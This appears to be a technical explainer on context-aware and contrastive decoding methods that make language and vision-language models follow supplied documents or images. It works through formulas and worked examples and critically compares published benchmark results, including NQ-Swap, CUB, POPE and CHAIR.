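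The contrast has less to correct when a model already reads its documents well. If the model gives "Three" a probability of 0.95 with the document, greedy decoding is right without the contrast. Many of the model's remaining errors will be ones that no contrast can fix. But the contrast still applies to all the answers the model would have got right, and it can change them.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. The question was who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage contained the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Ordinary sampling produced "Rashida Jones", but context-aware decoding produced "Zooey Rice". Without the passage, the model already gave the actress's name a high probability and the character's full name a low one, so the passage could raise the probability of the character's name much more.

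For example, suppose the right answer, "Rashida", has a probability of 0.70 with the passage and 0.60 without it, while the wrong answer, "Zooey", has 0.20 and 0.02. At α = 1, their weights are 0.70 × 1.17 = 0.82 and 0.20 × 10 = 2.0, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The plausibility cut-off would be 0.07, too low to remove "Zooey". At α = 0.5, the weights are 0.76 and 0.63, so the right answer ranks higher.

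In another of their examples, the passage gave the years the United States won Olympic gold in ice hockey, and context-aware decoding replaced the correct "1960" with "not provided". That phrase makes sense mainly as a comment on a passage, which is probably why the contrast favoured it.

Context-aware decoding can replace a correct answer with a wrong one even when the passage contains the correct answer. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. It answered "Michael Gambon" both without a passage and with one that named him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris", the actor who had died.

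Lee and colleagues measured both effects by running six instruction-tuned models on 724 questions, each with its swapped passage from NQ-Swap and its original one. They set α = 1 and used sampling. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, which are not comparable with the exact-match scores from 2023.

| Model | Swapped, ordinary | Swapped, context-aware | Original, ordinary | Original, context-aware |
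|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.6 | 63.0 | 73.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.5 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7 | 71.4 | 83.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.9 | 71.4 | 82.5 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 58.9 | 79.4 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.4 | 46.2 | 63.1 | 60.8 |

The two models that did worst on the swapped passages gained 10 to 12 points there, and the Qwen3 models gained less than 4. All six did worse on the original passages, and Llama lost almost as much on these as it gained on the swapped ones.

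If these results carried over, context-aware decoding would help Llama 3.1 8B on balance only if more than 47% of the documents contradicted what the model had learned in training, and Qwen3 8B only if more than 35% did. Few real collections are likely to contain that many contradictory documents. A smaller α would reduce both the gains and the losses, and later methods adjust α for each token.

The gains have not shrunk on every benchmark. On FaithEval's counterfactual problems, average accuracy across the six models rose from 63.6% to 73.7%. On MemoTrap, removing the instruction from the second prompt raised average accuracy only from 66.0% to 69.1%. Lee and colleagues got 72.0% when they kept the instruction in the second prompt but asked for a different ending. The two prompts then differed only in the requested word, so the contrast amplified the effect of that word rather than the general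 request to write a quote.

Many documents supply facts that a model never learned. The closest evidence on this case is in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). He, Yen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B statements drawn from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked it ambiguous questions with several correct answers. Context-aware decoding raised the share of correct answers the model found from 52.5% to 56.2%. On a second task, which asked for people with a given occupation born in a given place, the share of true statements fell from 65.9% to 63.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

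They also trained the same Llama model to write only what a supplied list of statements supports. The trained model scored 61.5% on the first task and 86.0% on the second. This is evidence against the view in *DeAL* that enforcing a requirement during decoding is more dependable than training the model to meet it, at least for a developer who has suitable training data. However, a developer can add context-aware decoding to an existing model the same day and switch it off later.

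### The cost of two passes

Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token of the answer, but it processes the document only once. Xu estimates the total computation as proportional to c + 2x + 2y, compared with c + x + y for ordinary decoding, where c, x and y are the numbers of tokens in the document, question and answer. For a document of 2,000 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 100, the increase is about 6%.

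The delay for the user is much larger, because the extra work occurs while the model generates the answer one token at a time. On a single graphics card, Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token with ordinary decoding and 0.077 seconds with the two passes run one after the other.

Software can instead run both passes together as a batch. The passes share the model's weights, but the batch needs extra memory for the second prompt and its intermediate results. Batching does not always save time. When Lee and colleagues ran three prompts as one batch for their own method, generation still took 3.1 times as long as with one prompt.

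The contrast can also weaken over a long answer. Once the answer contains "The document lists three wins", both passes will predict "three" when the number comes up again, leaving little difference to amplify. An error made where a fact first appears can therefore carry over into the rest of the answer. A reasoning model may copy much of the document into its intermediate steps, which would weaken the contrast before the final answer begins. Lee and colleagues ran their Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

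### Which models expose their logits

The exact method requires the score (logit) of every token in the vocabulary under both prompts, and control over which token comes next. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has both. Xu's code and the experiments by Lee and colleagues use Hugging Face's open-source Transformers library. Other serving software has to let a developer's code read the logits of both prompts at the same step and then append the same token to both, so a function that can adjust the logits of only one request at a time is not enough.

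Providers of closed-weight models offer at most the log probabilities of the top few tokens. These can replace logits in the formula because the two differ only by a constant that cancels. The GPT-3 interface that Whitammer and colleagues used in 2021 returned the top 100 tokens, but OpenAI now returns at most 20, and many of its models return none. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, support for such options varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

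A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message that most GPT-5 models return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do return log probabilities when the developer turns reasoning off. Tao and Agrawal could not run context-aware decoding on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because token-level logits were not available.

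Google has moved in a similar direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, would return log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that the option stopped working for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

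OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these reports, so a developer should send a test request to the intended model before planning to use the method.

If a provider returns the top 20 tokens, a developer can approximate the method for answers of one or two tokens. The plausibility cut-off keeps only the leading candidates in the prediction with the document, and those will usually be on the list. If one of them is missing from the list returned without the document, its probability without the document can't be higher than the lowest one on that list, which gives a minimum for its ratio. This approach is rarely practical for longer answers, because the provider would have to let the developer supply the beginning of each answer, and every token would take two requests, one of them resending the whole document.

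## Deciding where to contrast and how strongly

Context-aware decoding applies the same contrast weight to every token, whether or not the document contradicts the model. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3 8B on its own version of NQ-Swap, whose documents contain substituted answers. Fixed contrast raised the model's agreement with the swapped documents from 70.2% to 81.6% but lowered overall exact match from 34.5% to 30.3%.

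The drop in exact match is weak evidence because the scores don't fit their definitions, which makes it unclear what exact match measures. Agreement is the share of questions asked with a document for which the response matches the substituted answer. Overall exact match is supposed to cover every question, including copies asked without a document, so a method could in principle gain on one measure and lose on the other. But if half the prompts contain a document, agreement of 81.6% on that half contributes 40.8 points to overall exact match, which is already more than the reported 30.3. The two scores also differ in follow-up tests where every prompt had a document and they should have been identical.

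*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with Llama 3 8B, fixed contrast with α = 1 raised exact match on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 77.9%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose documents contain the correct answer, it cut exact match from 85.7% to 40.2%. When the document and the model's prior agree, there is no conflict to correct, and the contrast mostly amplifies accidental differences between the predictions made with and without the document.

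### Signals for setting the weight

Most remedies replace the fixed α with a weight αₜ computed for each token t. Lee and colleagues list methods that base αₜ on the divergence between the two predictions, their entropy, or the model's confidence.

AdaCAD uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With p and q as the predictions with and without the document, and m as their average, the weight is

αₜ = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

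This is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. In the Argentina example, the averages are 0.65 for "Two", 0.25 for "Three" and 0.10 for "Four", and the weight is 0.095. Greedy decoding switches to "Three" only if the weight is above 0.12, so AdaCAD still picks "Two", with a probability of 0.46 against 0.44 for "Three".

AdaCAD would have succeeded if the prior had been stronger. If the model without the document gave "Two" a probability of 0.97, "Three" 0.02 and "Four" 0.01, the weight would rise to 0.24, well above the 0.06 needed. The method therefore works best where the document changes the prediction a lot, and it can fail where the change is moderate, even if a small weight would have been enough.

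Wang and colleagues set a minimum weight of 0.3 for summaries and other long outputs, because the opening words of a long text tend to be generic and the two predictions differ little there.

COIECD sorts tokens into two groups instead of using a sliding scale. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, proposed it on the assumption that a token which doesn't conflict with memory should be about as surprising as the prior would lead one to expect. According to the formulas in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), the method treats token i as free of conflict if

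|−ln pᵢ − H(q)| < γ

where H(q) is the entropy of the prediction without the document and γ is a limit. With the recommended α of 1, tokens inside the limit keep their ordinary score with the document, and tokens outside it get the full contrast. In the Argentina example, H(q) is 0.64. "Two" has a surprise of 0.69 and "Three" of 0.92, so a limit of 0.25 would leave "Two" alone and multiply the score of "Three" by 4, which changes the answer. A limit of 0.30 would leave both alone. The result depends heavily on a setting that someone has to tune.

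Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, add the model's confidence. They combine a different measure of divergence, −2 ln Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), with the drop in entropy that the document causes and the lead of the most likely token over the runner-up. From these they compute a number λ between 0 and 1, and the new probability of each token is proportional to

pᵢ^λ × qᵢ^(1−λ)

This formula can't correct the Argentina answer at any value of λ. At λ = 1 it gives the ordinary prediction with the document, at λ = 0 it gives the prior, and in between it gives a compromise. Both predictions rank "Two" above "Three", so every compromise does too. The published formula for λ also reduces the document's influence as the conflict grows, but the accompanying text describes the opposite. The released program may work differently, since Tao and Agrawal tested CoCoA and describe it as a contrast with a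 varying weight.

Khandelwal and colleagues report these exact-match scores for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. Wang and colleagues had already published the figures for the first four methods.

| Decoding | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8 | 44.6 | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Fixed contrast | 77.9 | 36.0 | 40.2 | 39.5 |
| COIECD | 51.2 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 45.6 |
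| AdaCAD | 62.3 | 45.5 | 82.5 | 50.5 |
| CoCoA | 79.2 | 49.3 | 90.4 | 51.0 |

NQ-Swap is the only dataset made up entirely of conflicts. AdaCAD keeps about half of fixed contrast's gain on NQ-Swap and avoids nearly all of fixed contrast's losses on the other datasets. CoCoA appears to get the gain without the losses, but its results are hard to reconcile with its formula.

FIDES combines three signals, of which only the first is visible in the model's output:

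- Opposition is the Jensen–Shannon divergence again, computed with natural logarithms, so that its maximum is 0.69.
- Shift is the distance between the network's internal states with and without the document, averaged over all layers and divided by 10.
- Noise is the divergence between the prediction that can be read off the network's middle layer and its final prediction, both with the document, divided by 5.

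The software limits Shift and Noise to at most 1 and computes

αₜ = max(0.1, 1.5 × (0.5 × Opposition + 0.3 × Shift + 0.2 × Noise))

For Argentina, Opposition is 0.066. If Shift were 0.10 and Noise 0.50 (both invented values), the weight would be 0.24, enough to change the answer to "Three". Most of that weight would come from Noise, which measures how unsettled the prediction is and doesn't involve the document-free prediction.

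On the test that opened this section, FIDES scored 88.2% for agreement with the document and 43.4% for overall exact match, compared with 84.2% and 38.1% for AdaCAD. FIDES took about 8% more time per token than fixed contrast. With unaltered documents, it scored 91.3% for agreement, compared with 82.2% for ordinary decoding and 79.4% for fixed contrast.

Yu and colleagues argue that the method works because it concentrates on the few tokens where memory and document compete. They report an average weight of 0.84 on answer tokens and 0.25 on function words such as "the". The 0.84 is higher than their formula can produce, because with the average Opposition and Shift they give for answer tokens, the weight could not exceed 0.77 even if Noise were always at its maximum. They also found that removing any one signal lowered agreement. But removing a term from the sum also lowers the weight unless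 the remaining terms are rescaled, so the ablation may show only that a larger weight on these tokens helps.

### Falling back to the prediction without the document

None of the contrasts above can make a model ignore a useless document, because even at a weight of zero the model still predicts with the document in its context. Tao and Agrawal call it neutral regression when a document adds nothing useful but changes an answer the model would have gotten right without it. This can happen without any contrast. They asked a model when the United States normalized relations with China and supplied a passage mentioning a major announcement in 1978. The model correctly answered 1 January 1979 without the passage, but answered "1978" with it.

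Their remedy, No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding, chooses between predictions at each token:

1. If the divergence between the two predictions is at most 0.3, and the most likely token without the document leads the runner-up by at least 0.30, the software uses the prediction without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the most likely token with the document leads by at least 0.05, it uses the ordinary prediction with the document.
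3. Otherwise, it uses a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

With greedy decoding, the first rule picks the token that the model would have picked without the document, given the same answer so far. If the rule applies at every token, the whole answer is the same as it would be without the document. The method is "no worse" in this sense, and it preserves whatever the model has memorized, whether or not it is correct.

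This can be a serious defect in a system that has to answer from documents. In the Argentina example, the divergence is 0.095 and "Two" leads by 0.70 without the document, so the gate returns "Two". It would still return "Two" if the document raised the probability of "Three" to 0.60 and cut that of "Two" to 0.30, because the divergence would be 0.23, which is under the limit. The gate would then replace a correct, grounded answer with an outdated one.

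Raising the limit makes this trade-off steeper. Tao and Agrawal tested the first rule on questions that Llama 3.1 8B could already answer, each paired with a distracting passage, and on questions it needed the passage to answer. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of correct answers that stayed correct despite a distracting passage from 78.6% to 94.4%, but reduced accuracy on the questions that needed the passage from 90.2% to 45.5%. They chose 0.3 using these same examples, so the scores on them are probably somewhat inflated.

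The full method used the contrastive option for only 1–2% of tokens. In a small test with 100 questions of each type, removing that option hardly changed the results. Most of the benefit evidently came from choosing between the two predictions, and very little from contrasting them.

### Boosting words from the document

Other methods directly raise the probability of words in the document. The simplest version of *Context-Fidelity Boosting* adds a fixed number δ to the logit of every token that appears in the source. A δ of 1 multiplies the odds of each such token relative to tokens outside the source by e, or about 2.7. This version doesn't need to run the model without the document. Two more elaborate versions make one prediction per question without the document, and scale δ by how much it diverges from the prediction with the document. One of them also gives larger boosts to tokens that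 receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, use attention to work out which words the model is drawing on. They trained a simple classifier on 100 examples to recognise document tokens that carry the answer, using the share of attention that each token receives from ten selected heads. While the model generates, the software turns the classifier's results into a distribution U over the document's tokens and adds it to the prediction:

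new score of token i = pᵢ + α × H × Uᵢ

Here H is the entropy of the prediction, scaled between 0 and 1, so the correction is larger when the model is more uncertain. The correction can boost only tokens already among the ten most likely.

The argument for this design is that the correct answer usually ranks near the top of the model's predictions. When models answered wrongly with a document, the first token of the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens 66% of the time, compared with 26% without the document.

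The method raised average exact match across seven question sets from 43.1% to 49.3% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 57.8% to 58.4% for the chat version. Instruction-tuned models are more certain of their predictions, so the entropy that scales the boost is lower. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also warn that the classifier may fail on very long or noisy documents.

Unlike contrast, boosting the words in a document doesn't help when the answer requires counting, calculating or paraphrasing. The Argentina document lists three years but never contains the word "three", so neither boosting method would raise the probability of the right answer. A fixed boost also applies equally to relevant and irrelevant words, such as the names of the actress and the character in the passage "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice".

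These limits matter less in a summary, which reuses many of the source's words. On XSum, a set of news articles, the best version of Context-Fidelity Boosting gave Llama 3 8B a FactKB faithfulness score of 66.9, compared with 45.8 for fixed contrast. It did badly with contradictory documents, scoring about 35% on NQ-Swap, compared with 86.5% for AdaCAD. The main comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods helped.

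### Whether the gains hold up in other tests

Almost all of these results come from the people who proposed the methods. They test each other's methods as baselines, so readers can compare different groups' results for the same method. The table gives percentage scores on versions of NQ-Swap for Llama 3 8B, except in the last column, which is for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Decoding | Wang and colleagues | *Context-Fidelity Boosting* | Yu and colleagues | Tao and Agrawal |
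|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8 | not reported | 70.2 | 50.6 |
| Fixed contrast | 77.9 | 58.5 | 81.6 | 49.4 |
| COIECD | 51.2 | 6.3 | 82.8 | not reported |
| AdaCAD | 62.3 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 51.2 |

Fixed contrast scores 16 points above AdaCAD in one column and 28 points below it in the next. COIECD's scores range from 6% to 83%. CoCoA improved on ordinary decoding by 31 points in its developers' tests and by 2.4 in Tao and Agrawal's. The groups used different prompts, different versions of the models and slightly different questions, and one group sampled its answers while the others used greedy decoding. But differences this large also occur with the same version of a model. For Llama 2 13B, fixed contrast gained 25 points on NQ-Swap in Wang and colleagues' tests and 0.05 points in those of Huang, Zhang and colleagues.

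Scoring by exact match probably accounts for some of the gains. Tao and Agrawal scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers by exact match and also had GPT-4o mini judge whether they were right in meaning. Over their ten question sets, their method beat ordinary decoding with the document by an average of 13.5 points under exact match but 1.2 points under the judge, so most of the apparent improvement came from wording the answers in the expected form. NQ-Swap was an exception, with a gain of 4.0 points under exact match and 4.8 under the judge.

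The most useful outside test is *CUB*, by Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025). They had not invented most of the techniques they compared, and they kept apart three kinds of document:

- A gold document is relevant and supports the correct answer.
- A conflicting document is relevant but supports a different answer.
- An irrelevant document does not help with the question.

They compared seven techniques on up to nine models, from GPT-2 XL to Cohere's Command A. With gold and conflicting documents, a prediction scores if its first token is the one the document supports. With irrelevant documents, it scores if it matches what the model predicts without a document. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on Natural Questions, in per cent:

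| Technique | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 | 57.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 | 53.5 |
| Best of 12 prompts | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 | 57.2 |
| Separate relevance and faithfulness checks | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 | 63.9 |
| Switching off memory heads | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 | 55.5 |
| Switching off context heads | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 57.8 |
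| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 | 59.0 |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 | 61.0 |

Adaptive contrastive decoding, a method from 2024, uses entropy to weight the predictions with and without the document in order to resist irrelevant documents. It does so here, but loses 3 points on conflicting ones. The separate checks make extra calls to the model to judge whether the document is relevant and whether the answer follows it. They gain 42 points on irrelevant documents and lose 10 to 13 on the others.

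COIECD lowered this model's score for conflicting documents by 5 points, although it is meant to help with them. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it raised that score by 2 points but lowered the score for irrelevant documents by 7. The direction of the effect can therefore change with the size of the model.

Results were much better on simple artificial data. CounterFact consists of one-sentence facts, most of them about capitals, and its conflicting documents state a false claim. Choosing a better prompt raised the same Qwen model's agreement from 25.9% to 98.6% on CounterFact, but by less than 2 points on Natural Questions. The default prompt for CounterFact had contained no instructions or examples. Hagström and colleagues suspect that some techniques only make up for a poor prompt and don't improve results when the prompt is good.

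On DRUID, which pairs real claims with evidence from the web, no technique improved this model's overall score of 70.5%, and COIECD lowered it to 65.2%.

CUB does not include fixed contrast, AdaCAD, CoCoA or FIDES, and up to 14% of the Natural Questions passages it labels irrelevant may contain the answer. Its scoring also rewards a model for answering from memory when the document is irrelevant. A system that must rely on its documents should decline to answer in that case, but CUB would count that as a failure.

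### When the evidence is wrong or irrelevant

A method that makes a model follow its document also makes it follow the document's errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can faithfully repeat wrong or maliciously edited evidence. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the user wants to know what the document says or what is true, as with FaithEval's counterfactual documents.

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, make this choice explicit in a method called Intent-Guided Decoding. The prompt puts the system in strict mode, in which the model should follow the document, or in truth mode, in which it should prefer the correct answer if the document seems misleading. The software then makes three kinds of prediction. One uses the user's full prompt, another tells the model to follow a relevant snippet of the document, and the last averages three prompts that ask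 for an answer from memory. It combines them as

new probability of token i ∝ userᵢ × (contextᵢ / memoryᵢ)^λ

Unlike in earlier contrasts, λ can be negative, which pushes the answer towards memory. The size of λ depends on the divergence between the context and memory predictions. Below 0.10, the method leaves the user's prediction unchanged, and the correction reaches full strength at 0.35. The sign of λ depends on the mode and on which of the two predictions is more confident. If they are equally confident, λ is 0.8 times its maximum in strict mode and −0.4 times its maximum in truth mode. The method then weakens the correction if the favoured source looks unreliable.

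Before any of this, a filter can replace the whole answer with the remembered one. It does so if the memory prompts mostly produce the same answer, the remembered answer is at least three times as likely as the document's when the model answers from memory, and the user's prompt doesn't favour the document's answer.

Jin, Yang and Chen tested five models on six sets of 500 questions, three with correct documents and three with false ones. When the documents were false, their method gave the true answer up to 65.4 percentage points more often than ordinary decoding. They also report that it kept or improved agreement with the document in strict mode.

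The gain is large, but this method cannot distinguish a false document from an outdated memory. In the Argentina example, the remembered answer is eight times as likely as the document's, so the filter in truth mode would keep "Two", which is wrong. None of the six question sets was designed to test cases where a document corrects an outdated memory, although correcting outdated memory is one of the main reasons to supply documents.

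The filter could also fail in strict mode, because its published conditions don't depend on the mode. They rely on the strict instruction to make the model favour the document when given the user's prompt. If the instruction fails and the model still ranks "Two" narrowly first, at 0.50 against 0.40, the filter makes that ungrounded answer final.

The model's probabilities alone can't settle which source is right. Information from outside the model can help, such as the document's date, its publisher or a second independent source. If a company's price list is newer than the model's training data, for instance, the developer has good reason to prefer the list whenever the two conflict.

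A model should treat irrelevant documents differently, because they contain no answer to follow. Yu and colleagues added random documents to a set of questions about obscure subjects until half the material was irrelevant. Accuracy fell by 12.8 points with ordinary decoding, 14.1 with fixed contrast and 5.7 with FIDES. But random documents are easy to recognise, whereas the wrong passages a search engine returns are more likely to be related to the question without answering it, like the passage about China. On a set of such passages, fixed contrast cut Llama 3.1 8B's exact match from 36.2% to 11.4%.

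### Setting the weight for a particular system

Because published results vary this much, developers have to find the right weight by testing their own model on their own documents. The following procedure uses a few hundred questions.

1. Pair each question with an agreeing document, a copy edited to support a different answer, and an irrelevant document. The irrelevant one should be a near miss from the system's own search results.
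2. Write down the desired response in each case. For an irrelevant document, this may be the remembered answer or a refusal. For an edited one, it is the document's answer if the system should report what documents say.
3. Divide the questions into a tuning half and a held-out half, keeping all versions of a question together.
4. Improve the prompt first, using ordinary decoding on the tuning half. Otherwise the contrast may get the credit for repairing a bad prompt.
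5. Run the tuning half with α at 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with the plausibility cut-off on. Include AdaCAD's weight as a further candidate, since it needs no extra passes and almost no extra code.
6. Judge the answers by meaning, and count separately how many each setting corrects and how many it breaks.
7. Weight the results by how often each kind of document occurs in use, and choose the best setting.
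8. Run that setting and ordinary decoding once on the held-out half. If the advantage disappears, keep ordinary decoding.

The seventh step often determines the choice. Suppose α = 0.5 gains 20 points on conflicting documents, loses 2 on agreeing ones and loses 5 on irrelevant ones. If 5% of the documents conflict with the model's memory, 85% agree and 10% are irrelevant, the overall effect is 1.0 − 1.7 − 0.5, a loss of 1.2 points. If 20% conflict and 70% agree, the overall effect is a gain of 2.1 points. A developer who doesn't know these shares can estimate them by labelling a random sample of the system's past requests. If an answer that contradicts the document does far more harm than other errors, the developer should give it more weight, which favours a larger α. The developer has to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

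## Strengthening the influence of an image during decoding

As with documents, developers can strengthen an image's influence by contrasting two predictions. The software runs a vision-language model once with the image and once with the image damaged or missing, then favours the tokens that the intact image made more likely. Of the two founding methods, visual contrastive decoding (2023) subtracts the prediction made with a noisy copy of the image, and M3ID (2024) subtracts the prediction made with no image.

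### Subtracting a noisy copy

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". They reasoned that a noisy image makes a model rely on its prior, so the prediction from a noisy copy can be subtracted from the prediction for the original.

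Leng and colleagues add the noise in steps, each of which fades the picture slightly and changes every pixel at random. The formula is the same as in context-aware decoding, except that the noisy copy replaces the prompt without a document. They set the contrast weight α to 1 and kept the plausibility cut-off at a tenth of the most likely token's probability. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.50 and "black" 0.40 with the clear photograph, and 0.70 and 0.10 with the noisy one, the contrast multiplies 0.50 by 0.71 (0.50/0.70) and 0.40 by 4 (0.40/0.10). "Black" then scores higher, with 1.60 against 0.36 for "yellow".

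For this to work, the noise has to cause the same mistake that the model would make with the clear image. But noise also hides things, so a model asked whether there is a phone on a table may answer "No" because it can't make out a phone in the noisy photograph. Subtracting that prediction pushes the model towards "Yes", whether or not there is a phone.

### How POPE and CHAIR count invented objects

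Most results for these methods come from two tests. POPE, from 2023, consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and half of them concern objects that are present. The absent objects are "random" (any object), "popular" (common in the image collection) or "adversarial" (often found alongside objects that are in the picture, as forks are with dining tables). The images come from three collections, COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, with 3,000 questions of each type for each collection.

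Accuracy alone hides a lot on this test. A model that answers "Yes" to everything scores 50%, and two models with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. But because exactly half the objects are present, the accuracy A and the share of "Yes" answers Y together reveal both kinds of error:

share of present objects the model confirms = Y + A − 0.5

share of absent objects the model confirms = Y − A + 0.5

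CHAIR, a metric from 2018, compares the objects that a caption mentions with annotations of the picture, allowing for synonyms. It reports the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture and the share of captions with at least one such object. The COCO annotations cover 80 kinds of object, so CHAIR does not detect invented colours, actions or rarer objects. A model can also improve its score by describing less, so a fair test needs to report how many of the annotated objects the captions mention.

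On the random COCO questions, visual contrastive decoding raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 83.3% to 87.7%. Both results used random sampling, an odd choice for yes/no questions because it sometimes picks the less probable answer. In a supplementary test with greedy decoding, Leng and colleagues found a gain of only 1.4 points, from 87.1% to 88.5%.

The precision and recall reported for the greedy test imply that the model confirmed about 1,268 of the 1,500 present objects with the contrast and 1,144 without it. It also confirmed about 114 of the 1,500 absent objects with the contrast and 31 without it. The method was designed to reduce invented objects, but it nearly quadrupled them in this test. Accuracy rose only because the model also recognised more of the real objects.

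### M3ID's growing weight

Favero and colleagues found that an image's influence fades as a caption gets longer. Their method, Multi-Modal Mutual Information Decoding (M3ID), compensates by increasing the weight of the contrast with each token.

Let c be a token's log probability with the image and n its log probability without it. Favero and colleagues assume that c is a blend of n and m, where m is what a model that never lost track of the image would predict:

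c = γm + (1 − γ)n, where γ = e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of the token and λ is the rate of forgetting. At the start γ is 1, so the prediction depends fully on the image, and it then declines towards zero. Solving for m gives

m = c + ((1 − γ)/γ) × (c − n) = c + (e^(λt) − 1) × (c − n)

This is the usual contrast, except that the weight is e^(λt) − 1 instead of a fixed α, where t is the token's position. With λ = 0.02, the value that produced the best captions, the weight is 0.11 at token 5, 1.7 at token 50 and 6.4 at token 100.

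Favero and colleagues also estimated λ from how fast the image's influence fell and got 0.016, close to the tuned value. This supports the shape of the formula, but not the assumption that the model still needs the influence that has faded.

A contrast can only do harm on tokens that are obvious without the image, so M3ID turns it off whenever the probability of the most likely token is above a threshold (0.3 for captions). When the researchers raised the threshold to 1, so that the contrast always applied, captions became ungrammatical strings with stray Cyrillic words. M3ID has no plausibility cut-off to exclude such tokens.

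Overcorrection also makes captions leave out obvious things. In one of the paper's examples, an overcorrected caption describes a dog on a leash but not the man with it. The leash already makes a person likely, so the image adds little to the probability of "man". Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.25 with the image and 0.24 without it, and "jogger" has 0.05 with it and 0.02 without. At token 50, the contrast gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.24, so the model still generates "man". At token 100, the weights are 0.32 and about 18, so it generates "jogger".

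With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, raising λ from 0.02 to 0.1 made captions less complete and less accurate. The share of annotated objects they mentioned fell from 55.0% to 45.5%, and the share of invented objects rose from 5.8% to 7.2%.

### What M3ID achieved

The main experiments used early versions of LLaVA with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For CHAIR, the models described 5,000 COCO images. "Coverage" in the table is the share of annotated objects that the captions mention, and all figures are percentages.

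| Model and method | Invented objects | Captions with one | Coverage | POPE accuracy | "Yes" on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary | 8.1 | 17.5 | 53.3 | 64.9 | 84.0 |
| 7B, M3ID | 5.9 | 13.8 | 55.1 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| 7B, M3ID and training | 5.7 | 13.5 | 55.8 | 74.4 | 69.4 |
| 13B, ordinary | 7.4 | 18.5 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 83.7 |
| 13B, M3ID | 5.5 | 13.2 | 54.0 | 77.5 | 61.8 |
| 13B, M3ID and training | 5.3 | 12.6 | 54.2 | 79.2 | 59.5 |

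(The paper prints 51.1% as the last share of "Yes" answers, but its figures for the three types of question average 59.5%.)

M3ID reduced invented objects by about a quarter in both models without making the captions much less complete. Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the growing weight. Contrasting the predictions made with and without the image, using a fixed weight, lowered the share of invented objects to 6.3% for the smaller model and 6.5% for the larger one.

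If fading were the main problem, M3ID's growing weight should help most in long captions. The researchers tested this by asking for detailed descriptions. With the 13B model, 7.8% of the objects mentioned were invented under M3ID and 8.1% under the fixed weight, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With the 7B model, M3ID did clearly better, with 28.8% of captions containing an invented object compared with 33.7% for the fixed weight. However, its captions also covered less of the picture (67.4% compared with 69.9%).

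Favero and colleagues also checked individual captions, which few other groups do. With the 13B model, M3ID removed every invented object from 18% of captions and introduced one into 2.4% that had been free of them. These figures imply that 23.4% of the ordinary captions contained an invented object, but the main results give 18.5%, so they are probably best read as a rough ratio of captions corrected to captions made worse.

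### Training a model on contrasted captions

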